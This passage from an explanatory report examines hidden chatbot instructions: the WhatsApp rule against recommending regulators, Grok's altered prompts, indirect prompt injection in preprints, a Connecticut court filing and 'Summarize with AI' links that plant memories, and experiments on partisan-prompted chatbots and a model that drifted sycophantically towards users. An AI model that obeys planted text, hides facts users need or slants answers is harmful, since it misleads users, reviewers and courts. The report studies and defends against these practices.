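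The odds calculation used earlier for added text can show how large this difference is. To use invented numbers, suppose an ordinary Grok brings up South African farmers in one of every 100,000 replies about television, and a Grok with the altered prompt does so in one of every five. Such a reply is then 20,000 times as likely under the altered prompt.

Suppose an ordinary support chatbot mentions a regulator in 30% of its replies to locked-out users, and one instructed not to never does. A single reply that leaves out the regulator is almost no evidence of the instruction, because it is only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely from the instructed chatbot as from the ordinary one. Ten such replies in a row would be fairly strong evidence, since the ordinary chatbot would produce them only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But an individual user usually asks once or twice and has no reason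 to keep count.

Users can notice some omissions. A user who asks directly about the GDPR and gets only a suggestion to see a lawyer can tell that the chatbot is avoiding the subject. With the July version of Grok, users could easily see that the replies were hateful, but nothing in them pointed to an instruction about matching the tone of a thread.

Instructions to leave things out are common and often trivial. OpenAI's instructions for its coding assistant Codex, which Willison quoted in April 2026, forbid mention of goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless it is clearly relevant. The WhatsApp instruction matters more because it concerned information that could help users pursue a claim against the company that wrote the instruction.

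### What system prompts usually contain

Most instructions to chatbots are far more routine than these cases suggest. Patsakis and colleagues analysed their 407 leaked, reconstructed or published prompts, which came from 62 companies and other vendors. They divided each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and sorted the blocks by vocabulary. About 58% of the words were in blocks about tools and procedures, such as how to run a search or edit a file. Another 12% were in blocks about formatting and style, and 5% were in blocks about safety.

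The most forceful wording followed the same pattern. Of the 4,725 lines with markers such as "NEVER" or "IMPORTANT", 639 were about using tools and 56 were about harmful content.

These percentages are rough. The researchers checked a sample of 48 blocks and found that their method had sorted 35 correctly. For blocks labelled as tools or safety, it was right in four cases out of six. The collection also leans towards products whose prompts outsiders managed to extract, and more than a quarter of the prompts belong to coding tools, whose prompts contain a lot of text about files and commands.

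Word count is a poor measure of influence, as Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge. WhatsApp's instruction about regulators is twelve words long. It would make up about 0.2% of a chat assistant's prompt of average length (5,630 words), so a study of what prompts mostly contain would miss it. Most of the 102 blocks in WhatsApp's help pages clarified confusing terms, described paid plans or directed a question to the right page, and one protected users by forbidding the chatbot to suggest entering a false age.

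The corpus does make xAI's explanation for July more believable. Long prompts accumulate old and conflicting text. Patsakis and colleagues found 286 files that called for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 with language both for and against asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these instructions may apply to different situations, so they aren't necessarily contradictions. But when a prompt runs to thousands of words and is revised often, an outdated instruction can survive or come back without anyone intending it.

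### Why companies keep instructions hidden

Companies have several reasons for not showing users the instructions they give chatbots. Neumann and colleagues list preventing attacks that exploit the prompt's wording, stopping users from finding and evading safety measures, keeping safeguards consistent and protecting proprietary methods. Product design is another reason, since a game character or a foreign-language practice partner would be less useful if every reply came with a page of instructions.

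The security argument has some force for particular details. Publishing the exact phrases that trigger a safety check, for example, makes the check easier to avoid. But secrecy has a poor record as a general defence. Patsakis and colleagues note that instructions not to disclose the prompt are the most common protective measure in their collection, yet most of the prompts in it got out anyway. Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's prompts and still runs the product, so at least that much disclosure is workable.

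Companies can cite design reasons for very different instructions. In *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, 404 Media reported that Grok's website had revealed the instructions for several characters, including a romantic companion and a therapist. xAI had instructed another character to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the theory that a secret global cabal controls the world. Someone who chooses a conspiracy-minded character expects it to talk about cabals, but probably hasn't agreed to let it deliberately try to persuade them.

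None of these reasons explains why WhatsApp would need to hide a rule against recommending regulators. Knowing the rule wouldn't help anyone attack the chatbot or copy a valuable technique. A company might prefer to hide the rule because users would object to it, but that gives users a reason to want to see it.

### Who publishes prompts

Few AI companies publish their system prompts, even now. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, covered eight companies in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and found that only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their main systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again credited Anthropic for publishing its prompts.

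Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes, which has made some policy changes visible. Neumann and colleagues describe how, within months, Claude's prompt went from allowing sexual or violent themes in creative writing under certain conditions to prohibiting graphic content of either kind. The published prompts don't cover products that other companies build on Claude.

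Readers of Anthropic's published text would probably also overestimate how much of Claude's instructions concern ethics and safety. For the five Claude models that Patsakis and colleagues could compare, about 35% of the published text concerned safety, against 9% of the much longer leaked versions. For four of the five models, the leaked file contained at least three-quarters of the published text word for word, which suggests that the published text is genuine, though incomplete.

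xAI's position is less clear. xAI still listed a public collection of Grok prompts in October 2025, but in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its user-facing chat systems. Either xAI's practice had lapsed by then or Willison didn't think it was complete enough to count.

There was good reason to doubt that the prompts xAI published were complete. In May 2025, xAI promised that the public could review "every prompt change", according to the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Less than two months later, the line about offending politically correct people was missing from the entire published prompt history. When Willison read the published prompts on 10 July, the omission led him to suspect the wrong line, which encouraged well-substantiated claims even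 if they were politically incorrect. xAI had deleted that line the day before.

Willison proposed that xAI update the public collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, instead of by hand. That would prevent honest delays and mistakes, but it wouldn't cover text that reaches the model by another route. xAI's outdated instructions came in through code that fed the Grok account, and WhatsApp's were in help pages. A company could publish everything in a file called "system prompt" and still leave out both kinds of instructions.

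In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta worried in May 2025 that xAI's publication of Grok's instructions might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. DiResta also called for companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour in response to news, a regulator or an executive's decision, and to keep audit trails for outputs. With an audit trail, an investigator could match a particular reply to the instructions in force at the time, which isn't possible with a public file alone.

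The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in the report they write on a model. That report goes to regulators, so it doesn't inform users directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency. Privacy and freedom from bias ranked high among the values they wanted prompts to reflect. They also wanted some control over the instructions, but how much and what kind depended on the aspect of the chatbot's behaviour.

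This is good evidence that users wouldn't choose secrecy, at least once someone has explained system prompts to them, but weaker evidence that publishing the prompts would help them. People who say they want to see a prompt may never read one that runs to thousands of words, and a survey of preferences can't show whether those who do would recognize a slant. The three lines that xAI blamed in July suggest that even an attentive reader could miss a dangerous instruction.

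Publishing these instructions may therefore be most useful to journalists, researchers and competitors, who can read them closely and warn others. Ordinary users would benefit indirectly, as they do from published company accounts that few of them read.

### Detecting an unannounced change

An outsider can look for changes in the instructions or in the chatbot's answers. Comparing instructions is easy when companies publish them. Open Terms Archive tracks companies' terms and policies this way. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) used it to report that WhatsApp had expanded the data it collects from people who contact support. The same method would work for published prompts and for the source code of help pages, where Redact found the hidden blocks.

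Comparing leaked prompts is much less reliable than comparing official ones. Anthropic's official prompts for its Sonnet models changed by about 1,300 words from one release to the next, counting additions and deletions. In one collection of leaked Claude prompts, the figure was about 15,000. Patsakis and colleagues attribute much of that difference to the leaks, since one extraction may capture sections that another missed. Someone monitoring leaked prompts would repeatedly mistake these gaps for real changes to the prompts.

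The alternative is to ask a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and compare how often certain content appears. This requires no cooperation from the company and works well for large changes. If a support chatbot went from mentioning regulators in 30% of replies to 5%, about 35 replies before the change and 35 after would give an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the figure fell only from 30% to 25%, the same chance of detecting it would require about 1,250 replies in each period.

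Monitoring many subjects also produces more false alarms. With 200 subjects and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about ten would appear to change each round even if the company had changed nothing. The monitor would have to set a stricter threshold, which requires still more replies, or repeat the test for any subject that appeared to change.

A real change in the answers could also come from a new model, a new search system or different web pages. If the company sells direct access to the same model, the monitor can ask both versions the same questions. If only the consumer chatbot's answers change, the cause is probably the text or software around the model. If both sets of answers change, the company has probably altered the model itself. Neither result identifies the instruction, but either one gives journalists and regulators a specific question to ask the company.

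How quickly a company fixes a problem also matters. In May 2025, xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring, but its July update stayed live for 16 hours, even though the company noticed the problem the next morning. Outside monitors could hardly have acted faster, since the replies were conspicuous and users were already posting them. Outside monitors would add more in cases like WhatsApp's, where individual users have nothing to report.

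Knowing what to ask is difficult, because a monitor can only count mentions of a regulator after thinking of regulators as something the chatbot might leave out. One practical source of questions is the information that companies must give people by law. WhatsApp's European privacy policy lists rights to access, correct and erase data and to complain to an authority. A monitor could test whether the support chatbot mentions each right when it is relevant to a user's problem.

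## Hidden instructions in papers, court filings and web links

Sometimes a third party, rather than the user or the company behind a chatbot, steers its answers by placing text in a document or link where people will overlook it but the model will read it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user asks for a summary or a review and takes the result as neutral.

### Material to read and instructions to follow

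Suppose a recruiter's software sends a model a CV with an instruction to score it against a job's requirements. If the applicant has hidden a request for approval in the CV, the model may carry it out. The example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Programmers can separate commands from data in a database so that it never runs data as a command. A language model has no such boundary, so the text of the CV can affect its reply just as the recruiter's instruction does. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

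Chatbot products label the parts of the context window, and companies train models to give instructions in documents and web pages no authority. But the labels are also text in the prompt. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds, even when its label identifies a different source. So a model may treat a sentence on a web page as the user's request because it reads like one.

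*ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model itself. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which is normally the same whether the token appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* transforms the numbers for document text, so the two kinds of text differ from the first step of processing. Models built this way separated instructions from documents better, even without special safety training.

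Better separation wouldn't stop false information, though. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report with a false security certification hidden in it. The hidden text contains no instruction, so a model that never follows instructions in documents can still repeat the claim in its summary. A person checking the summary against the visible report would find no source for the claim, but few people who ask for a summary check it this way.

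### Requests for praise in academic papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers now get help from a chatbot. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden requests for favourable reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries.

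Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found hidden prompts in 18 manuscripts. Ten were requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three set out a whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the requests were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

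Lin found the papers with ordinary web searches for typical phrases, since search engines also index text that people can't see. The same searches found no such papers on four other preprint sites. The real number is probably higher than 18, because an author could hide a request in the copy sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

Lin identifies no review that the hidden text changed, so nobody knows whether it misled anyone. If it did, the victims would include the reviewer, the editor who relied on the review, and other authors competing for the same places.

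The authors reacted differently when the requests came to light. An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called them inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper, according to Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST*. KAIST promised guidelines on using AI. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

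### Was it a trap?

The professor is responding to a real problem, since some reviewers use chatbots for their reviews. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes a researcher who received a review that still contained the chatbot's offer of a version with "improved clarity and structure". The professor argues that if a conference forbids reviewers to use AI, hidden text can affect only those who break the rules.

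Lin replies that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by making the chatbot review a different paper. A request for praise gets the author a better score but is a poor way to catch anyone, because an enthusiastic review could equally come from a person who liked the paper.

Journals' rules on using AI in peer review also vary. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned it, 32% allowed it under certain conditions and 22% gave no guidance. So a hidden request could mislead a reviewer who was following the rules.

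The defence fails even when a conference bans AI-written reviews completely. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, did so in 2025 but still called hidden requests for praise misconduct. In a statement that Willison quoted, they compared such a request to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They accepted hidden text meant only to detect AI use.

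*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML itself used hidden instructions in 2026 to detect reviews written by chatbots. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both was very strong evidence that a chatbot had written at least part of it. After checking each case by hand, the organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers, about 2% of submissions.

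A similar trap at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, drew objections in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer rejected a paper after noticing hidden text in it, which he assumed the authors had added. He reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second paper, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports. Auer argued that such traps damage trust by treating reviewers as suspects.

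Announcing the trap in advance, without revealing the phrases, would have prevented Auer's mistake and probably wouldn't make the trap useless. Agarwal and colleagues write that ICML's method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and it still caught 506 people.

### How often models obey

HOP, a Dutch news agency for higher education, tried one of the preprints on two chatbots. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, reports the results. Perplexity recommended accepting the paper and repeated the hidden text's praise almost word for word. ChatGPT recognized the paper as one already flagged for hidden text and called the practice a serious breach of integrity. But when HOP reworded the request slightly, ChatGPT recommended a "strong accept" and mentioned no problem. Both chatbots gave less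 enthusiastic reviews of a copy without the hidden text and pointed out possible weaknesses.

The clean copy mattered because chatbots often review papers generously even without hidden instructions. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) analysed 1,000 AI-written reviews and found that simple hidden requests could raise acceptance to 100%, but that many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them. However, HOP tested only one paper, and a chatbot's review can change from run to run.

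Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a much larger comparison. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers from three past conferences, once as submitted and once with a hidden request for a positive review. The researchers then took the papers that each model had first scored below 8 out of 10 and counted how many rose to 8 or more. The results for five of the models, with the range across the three conferences, were:

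| Model | Release | Low-scoring papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 25–68% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |

GPT-5.4 scores harshly, which makes an 8 harder to reach, but only 7–13% of its scores rose at all, compared with 74–79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The newest model in the table was among the most likely to follow the hidden instructions, so newer models aren't reliably safer. The test doesn't include Google's larger models, which may resist better.

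Li and colleagues also report that the hidden request softened the written criticism, even from models that barely changed their scores. With the request present, Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer negative remarks on about 39% of papers. This result is harder to interpret, because the number of negative remarks could also fall by chance between two reviews of the same paper without the request, and Li and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

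A model that resists hidden requests for praise may still follow other hidden instructions. When ICML's organisers tested their trap shortly before the 2026 submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. One likely reason is that the instruction looked harmless. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely heavily on recognising familiar attacks. That would also explain why a small change of wording was enough to make ChatGPT comply in HOP's test.

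Google's security team expects to keep working on indirect prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### A court filing in Connecticut

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion with instructions hidden in tiny white type. They directed any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and to help reverse a clerk's decision against him. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the case on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions didn't mislead anyone there.

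Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain himself. The plaintiff responded with more filings that contained hidden text, this time jokes and a link to a video. He said the original instructions were an audit of the court's systems. In 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he argues that the text would reveal the court's use of AI if there was any, and that otherwise nobody would ever find it. But a ruling in his favour wouldn't have shown that the court used AI, since judges grant motions without it too. The authors' trap defence has the same weakness.

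On 6 August, Spader barred the plaintiff from filing electronically but let the lawsuit continue. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't see or answer. He wrote that the plaintiff could have used "plain, visible words" to address the court's possible use of AI. So he objected to the steering because it was hidden, since the other side could have responded to an explicit request.

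Spader also pointed out a gap in Connecticut's rules on AI. The rules require people to verify an AI tool's output before they file it, which helps against invented court cases but not against someone who tampers with what another person's tool reads.

Bush and Gray describe the decision as apparently the first in the US to punish such an attempt against a court. Masnick (2026) notes in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* that a Brazilian labour court had fined lawyers for a similar attempt earlier in the year. *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom* reports that the Brazilian court's AI system flagged the text.

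404 Media gave the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed the text and ignored it. The ruling is encouraging, but 404 Media doesn't report testing a copy without the hidden text, and ChatGPT might have rejected the motion anyway. ChatGPT mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a user who didn't ask wouldn't have learned that someone had tried to influence the answer. Masnick reports that when lawyers ran their own tests, some models pointed out hidden text and others didn't.

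Courts and journals can check documents without relying on a model's judgement. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software recognizes in an image of the page. Words that appear only in the stored text are probably hidden.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's chatbot with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these requests also include instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. An instruction stored in the assistant's memory can affect its answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

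Microsoft's researchers found the requests by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days they counted 50 different requests from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses was a security firm. Free tools made the buttons easy to add. The most aggressive requests were meant to store whole passages of marketing copy.

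A request in a web link differs from hidden text in a paper because it arrives as the user's own message. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from documents could follow it, since the product presents it as coming from someone with authority. The words may be on the screen, but someone who has just clicked a summary button has little reason to read them. Once stored, the request looks like a preference the user chose.

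Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request or whether anyone bought something as a result. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is made up. The requests' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported problems in its own assistant, Copilot.

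Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead and to delete any stored memories they don't recognize. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but checking the list of saved memories is better, because the assistant's explanation would be weak evidence, as Grok's account of itself was.

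## History summaries and political chats with a slant

Four experiments measured changes in people's political opinions, and their results seem to conflict. Short history texts and chatbots with a hidden partisan instruction changed people's opinions. A chatbot instructed to argue against its users had little measurable effect on their opinions and instead shifted towards their views. Chatbots with no political instruction also changed people's opinions.

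### Four versions of the same history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short account of the past can change opinions about the present. The 1,912 participants resembled the US population in age, education, politics and other respects. Each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students demanded courses on the history and cultures of ethnic minorities.

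The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions. The comparison text came from Wikipedia. They lightly edited the articles to match the length of the AI summaries, without removing core information, according to *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the other three. For the default version, the system prompt told the model to act as a historian and teacher but gave it no political direction. For the liberal and conservative versions, the prompt contained questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give.

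Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
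| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. All three differences were statistically significant but small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a random reader of the default summary is more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For the liberal summary, the figure is about 58%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two differences would be about 2.5 and 5 points.

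The researchers asked for opinions only after the reading, so these differences are not belief shifts in the strict sense. They are still fair estimates of the texts' effects, because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start.

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes the default summary's effect as a shift from leaning towards a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. This is accurate but makes the change sound larger than it was, because the two averages, 3.47 and 3.57, fall just on either side of 3.5.

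### Default slant and prompted slant

The default summary tests whether the model slants its account when nobody has asked it to take sides. The historian role probably didn't cause the slant. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o also wrote liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events with a simpler system prompt that left the role out.

However, the experiment measured this slant against Wikipedia, and Karell and colleagues don't consider any source unbiased. The default summaries made readers more liberal than Wikipedia did, but the result doesn't show how far either text was from neutral.

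The AI summaries also had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia text and scored as more readable, and people who read the default version answered more factual questions correctly than Wikipedia's readers did (d = 0.48). A clearer account of the strikers' grievances might win them sympathy without any slant. But readers of the conservative AI summary did slightly better still on the facts, and their opinions were more conservative than those of Wikipedia's readers, so readability alone can't explain both results.

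A better reason for caution is that Shu and colleagues found no significant default effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this could be due to a lack of data. But a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, moderately favoured no effect in each group. If the effect were zero in every group, it would be zero overall, so the true default effect may be smaller than 0.1.

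The evidence for prompted slant is stronger. The liberal summary moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21. The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them 0.17 in the conservative direction.

Conservatives responded to the liberal summary, but liberals did not respond to the conservative one. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative prompt may have conflicted with the model's own tendencies, while the liberal prompt agreed with them. Resistance to texts that contradict one's politics would explain the liberals' result but not the conservatives'.

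The choice of comparison text also affects which prompt looks stronger. The default summary is a better baseline than Wikipedia because a prompt's effect is the difference it makes to the same model's output. Compared with the default summary, the liberal prompt moved the average opinion by 0.10, and the conservative prompt moved it by 0.21 in the other direction. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal prompt seems to have twice the effect of the conservative one, but that comparison also includes any slant the model already had.

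An auditor who obtains a system prompt can see any partisan instruction in it. But a default slant isn't written in any prompt, so readers would have to study the model's answers to find it, even if the company published every instruction it gives the model.

### How an accurate text can change an opinion

The AI summaries were factually accurate. The researchers based their knowledge questions on information found in all four versions, but the versions could still differ in the other facts they included and in how they described the shared ones.

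A summary can mislead by its choice of facts even when every sentence is true. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a strike, five favourable to the strikers and five unfavourable, and a summary has room for four. One writer picks three favourable facts and one unfavourable, and another does the reverse. A reader who takes the four facts as a fair sample will conclude that 75% of the evidence favours the strikers after reading the first summary, or 25% after reading the second, when the true figure is 50%.

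Framing changes the emphasis or wording of a fact. "Sixty-five thousand workers stopped work in solidarity" and "a walkout by 65,000 workers disrupted the city" can describe the same event. The first draws attention to the strikers' motives and the second to the disruption for everyone else.

A fact-checker would pass all of these texts. A reader would need to know the missing facts or think of another way to describe the event to notice the slant, and people who ask for a summary usually can't do either. The Yale experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from selection rather than framing. Separating the two would require versions that present the same facts in the same order and differ only in wording.

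### Chatbots with a hidden partisan instruction

Participants in the history experiment couldn't ask questions or object. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) let 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk freely with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version and didn't say that it might be biased.

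To create the partisan versions, the software added an instruction to every message the participant sent. Petrova (2025) quotes one in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*: "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat." The researchers added further instructions for particular topics. On a political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none.

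In one task, participants gave their opinion on two little-known topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. One was a topic conservatives typically support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was one liberals typically support, such as the Lacey Act, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. About 81% of participants used the chatbot like a search engine, beginning by asking what the topic was.

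On the conservative topics, the liberal chatbot reduced support among both parties compared with the neutral one. The conservative chatbot increased support among Democrats but not significantly among Republicans, who may already have agreed too strongly to move much further. For Democrats, the regression coefficient was 0.98, which means that the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction by e^0.98, or about 2.7.

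On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support by similar amounts in both parties, with coefficients of 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. That shift could be another default slant, even though the model mostly refused to take sides on a questionnaire. But people may also come to like a wildlife law once they learn what it does, whoever explains it. A group that read about the topics without a chatbot would help distinguish the two explanations.

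In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They submitted a first budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final one. The largest changes came when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's. In percentage points of the budget, they were:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
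|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These figures compare each group's first and final budgets without subtracting the neutral group's changes. In separate tests against the neutral group, four of the eight changes were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold: Democrats' changes to education and veteran services, and Republicans' changes to education and public safety.

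Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the budget chats and had people check a sample. The partisan chatbots didn't use a clearly different mix of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, from the neutral one (p = 0.07). But the conservative chatbot's replies more often discussed security and public safety, and the liberal one's more often discussed fairness and economic issues. This difference in framing fits the idea that emphasis can change a decision without unusual rhetoric, although the study didn't test whether the framing caused the changes.

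### Noticing the slant did not seem to help

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether their chatbot had been biased. Among those whose chatbot had been told to respond as a committed partisan, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it probably or definitely had been. The rest did not recognize the bias.

Even 54% may overstate how many detected the slant, because some people would call any chatbot biased. In their analysis of detection, the researchers didn't account for how often users of the neutral chatbot called it biased too.

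Participants who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who didn't. Awareness might still protect people, though. The researchers didn't randomly assign it, and people whose views changed a lot might have been more likely to look back and suspect the chatbot, which would hide a protective effect. The groups were also small, and someone who realises only at the end that a chatbot is biased has had little chance to resist it.

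The evidence that knowledge of AI helps is weak too. About a third of Democrats and just under half of Republicans rated their own knowledge as above average. The only statistically significant result was among Democrats discussing conservative topics (p = 0.01), with weaker signs in two parts of the budget task. There were at least twelve such comparisons, across two parties, two kinds of topic and four budget items. If the comparisons were independent and knowledge made no difference, at least one would reach p = 0.01 about 11% of the time.

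Fisher and colleagues call this finding a hypothesis for further research, but later recommend AI education as possibly a more robust remedy than changing the models. Their data don't support that recommendation well. People who say they know a lot about AI may also differ from other people in education, age or confidence, so a course on AI wouldn't necessarily make others as resistant.

### A debate in which the model gave way

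Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people to discuss familiar controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. Each person rated a proposal and explained their view. The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to argue the opposite side. Some participants used a standard chatbot, and others used one whose system prompt also included their personal details and earlier opinions. A control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. Everyone spent at least ten minutes on the task.

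People's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale after the standard chatbot, 0.93 after the personalized one and 0.75 in the control group. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the control. The researchers conclude that human opinions barely shifted.

This conclusion is too strong, because the control group also read an argument against its view. The experiment tested whether debating a chatbot changes people's views more than reading a statement does. If both persuaded people equally well, the difference would be zero.

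The averages also ignore direction. Someone who moved from 2 to 3 and someone who moved from 3 to 2 both count as a change of 1, so persuasion, hardening of views and careless answers all add to the total. Even if the average effect of chatting was small, in 36 of the 166 conversations the gap between person and model narrowed mainly because the person moved towards the chatbot's side.

The estimate is also imprecise. The standard chatbot's extra effect was 0.12 points with a standard error of 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval is about −0.22 to 0.46, or −5.5 to 11.6 points on a 100-point scale. The 5-point effect of the liberal history summary falls well inside this range, so the two results are compatible.

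The model moved much more. When the researchers asked it to rate the proposal again after each conversation, the standard chatbot had moved 1.19 points towards the user's side, and the personalized one 1.48. This usually brought the model closer to neutral but not to the other side. The prompt had put the model close to the extreme opposite the user, so it had far more room to move towards the user than away. Still, users' objections weakened an instruction that was supposed to set the model's position throughout the debate. This is consistent with sycophancy, and it means a steered chatbot may become less one-sided when users argue with it.

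People noticed only part of this. They perceived the gap as narrowing about two-thirds as much as it did with the standard chatbot, once the different scales are accounted for.

### Chatbots close to their default settings

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use, since most people don't ask a chatbot to oppose them and most chatbots aren't instructed to act as partisans. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The only instruction in the system prompt was to keep the model's name and maker secret. Participants could edit a suggested opening message that asked the chatbot to help them explore their own views. A control group chatted about travel.

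On a scale from 0 to 10, the average participant's rating changed by 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 points on questions about how chatbots should behave. These averages count changes in either direction, but the people who discussed policy moved significantly more than those who discussed travel. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

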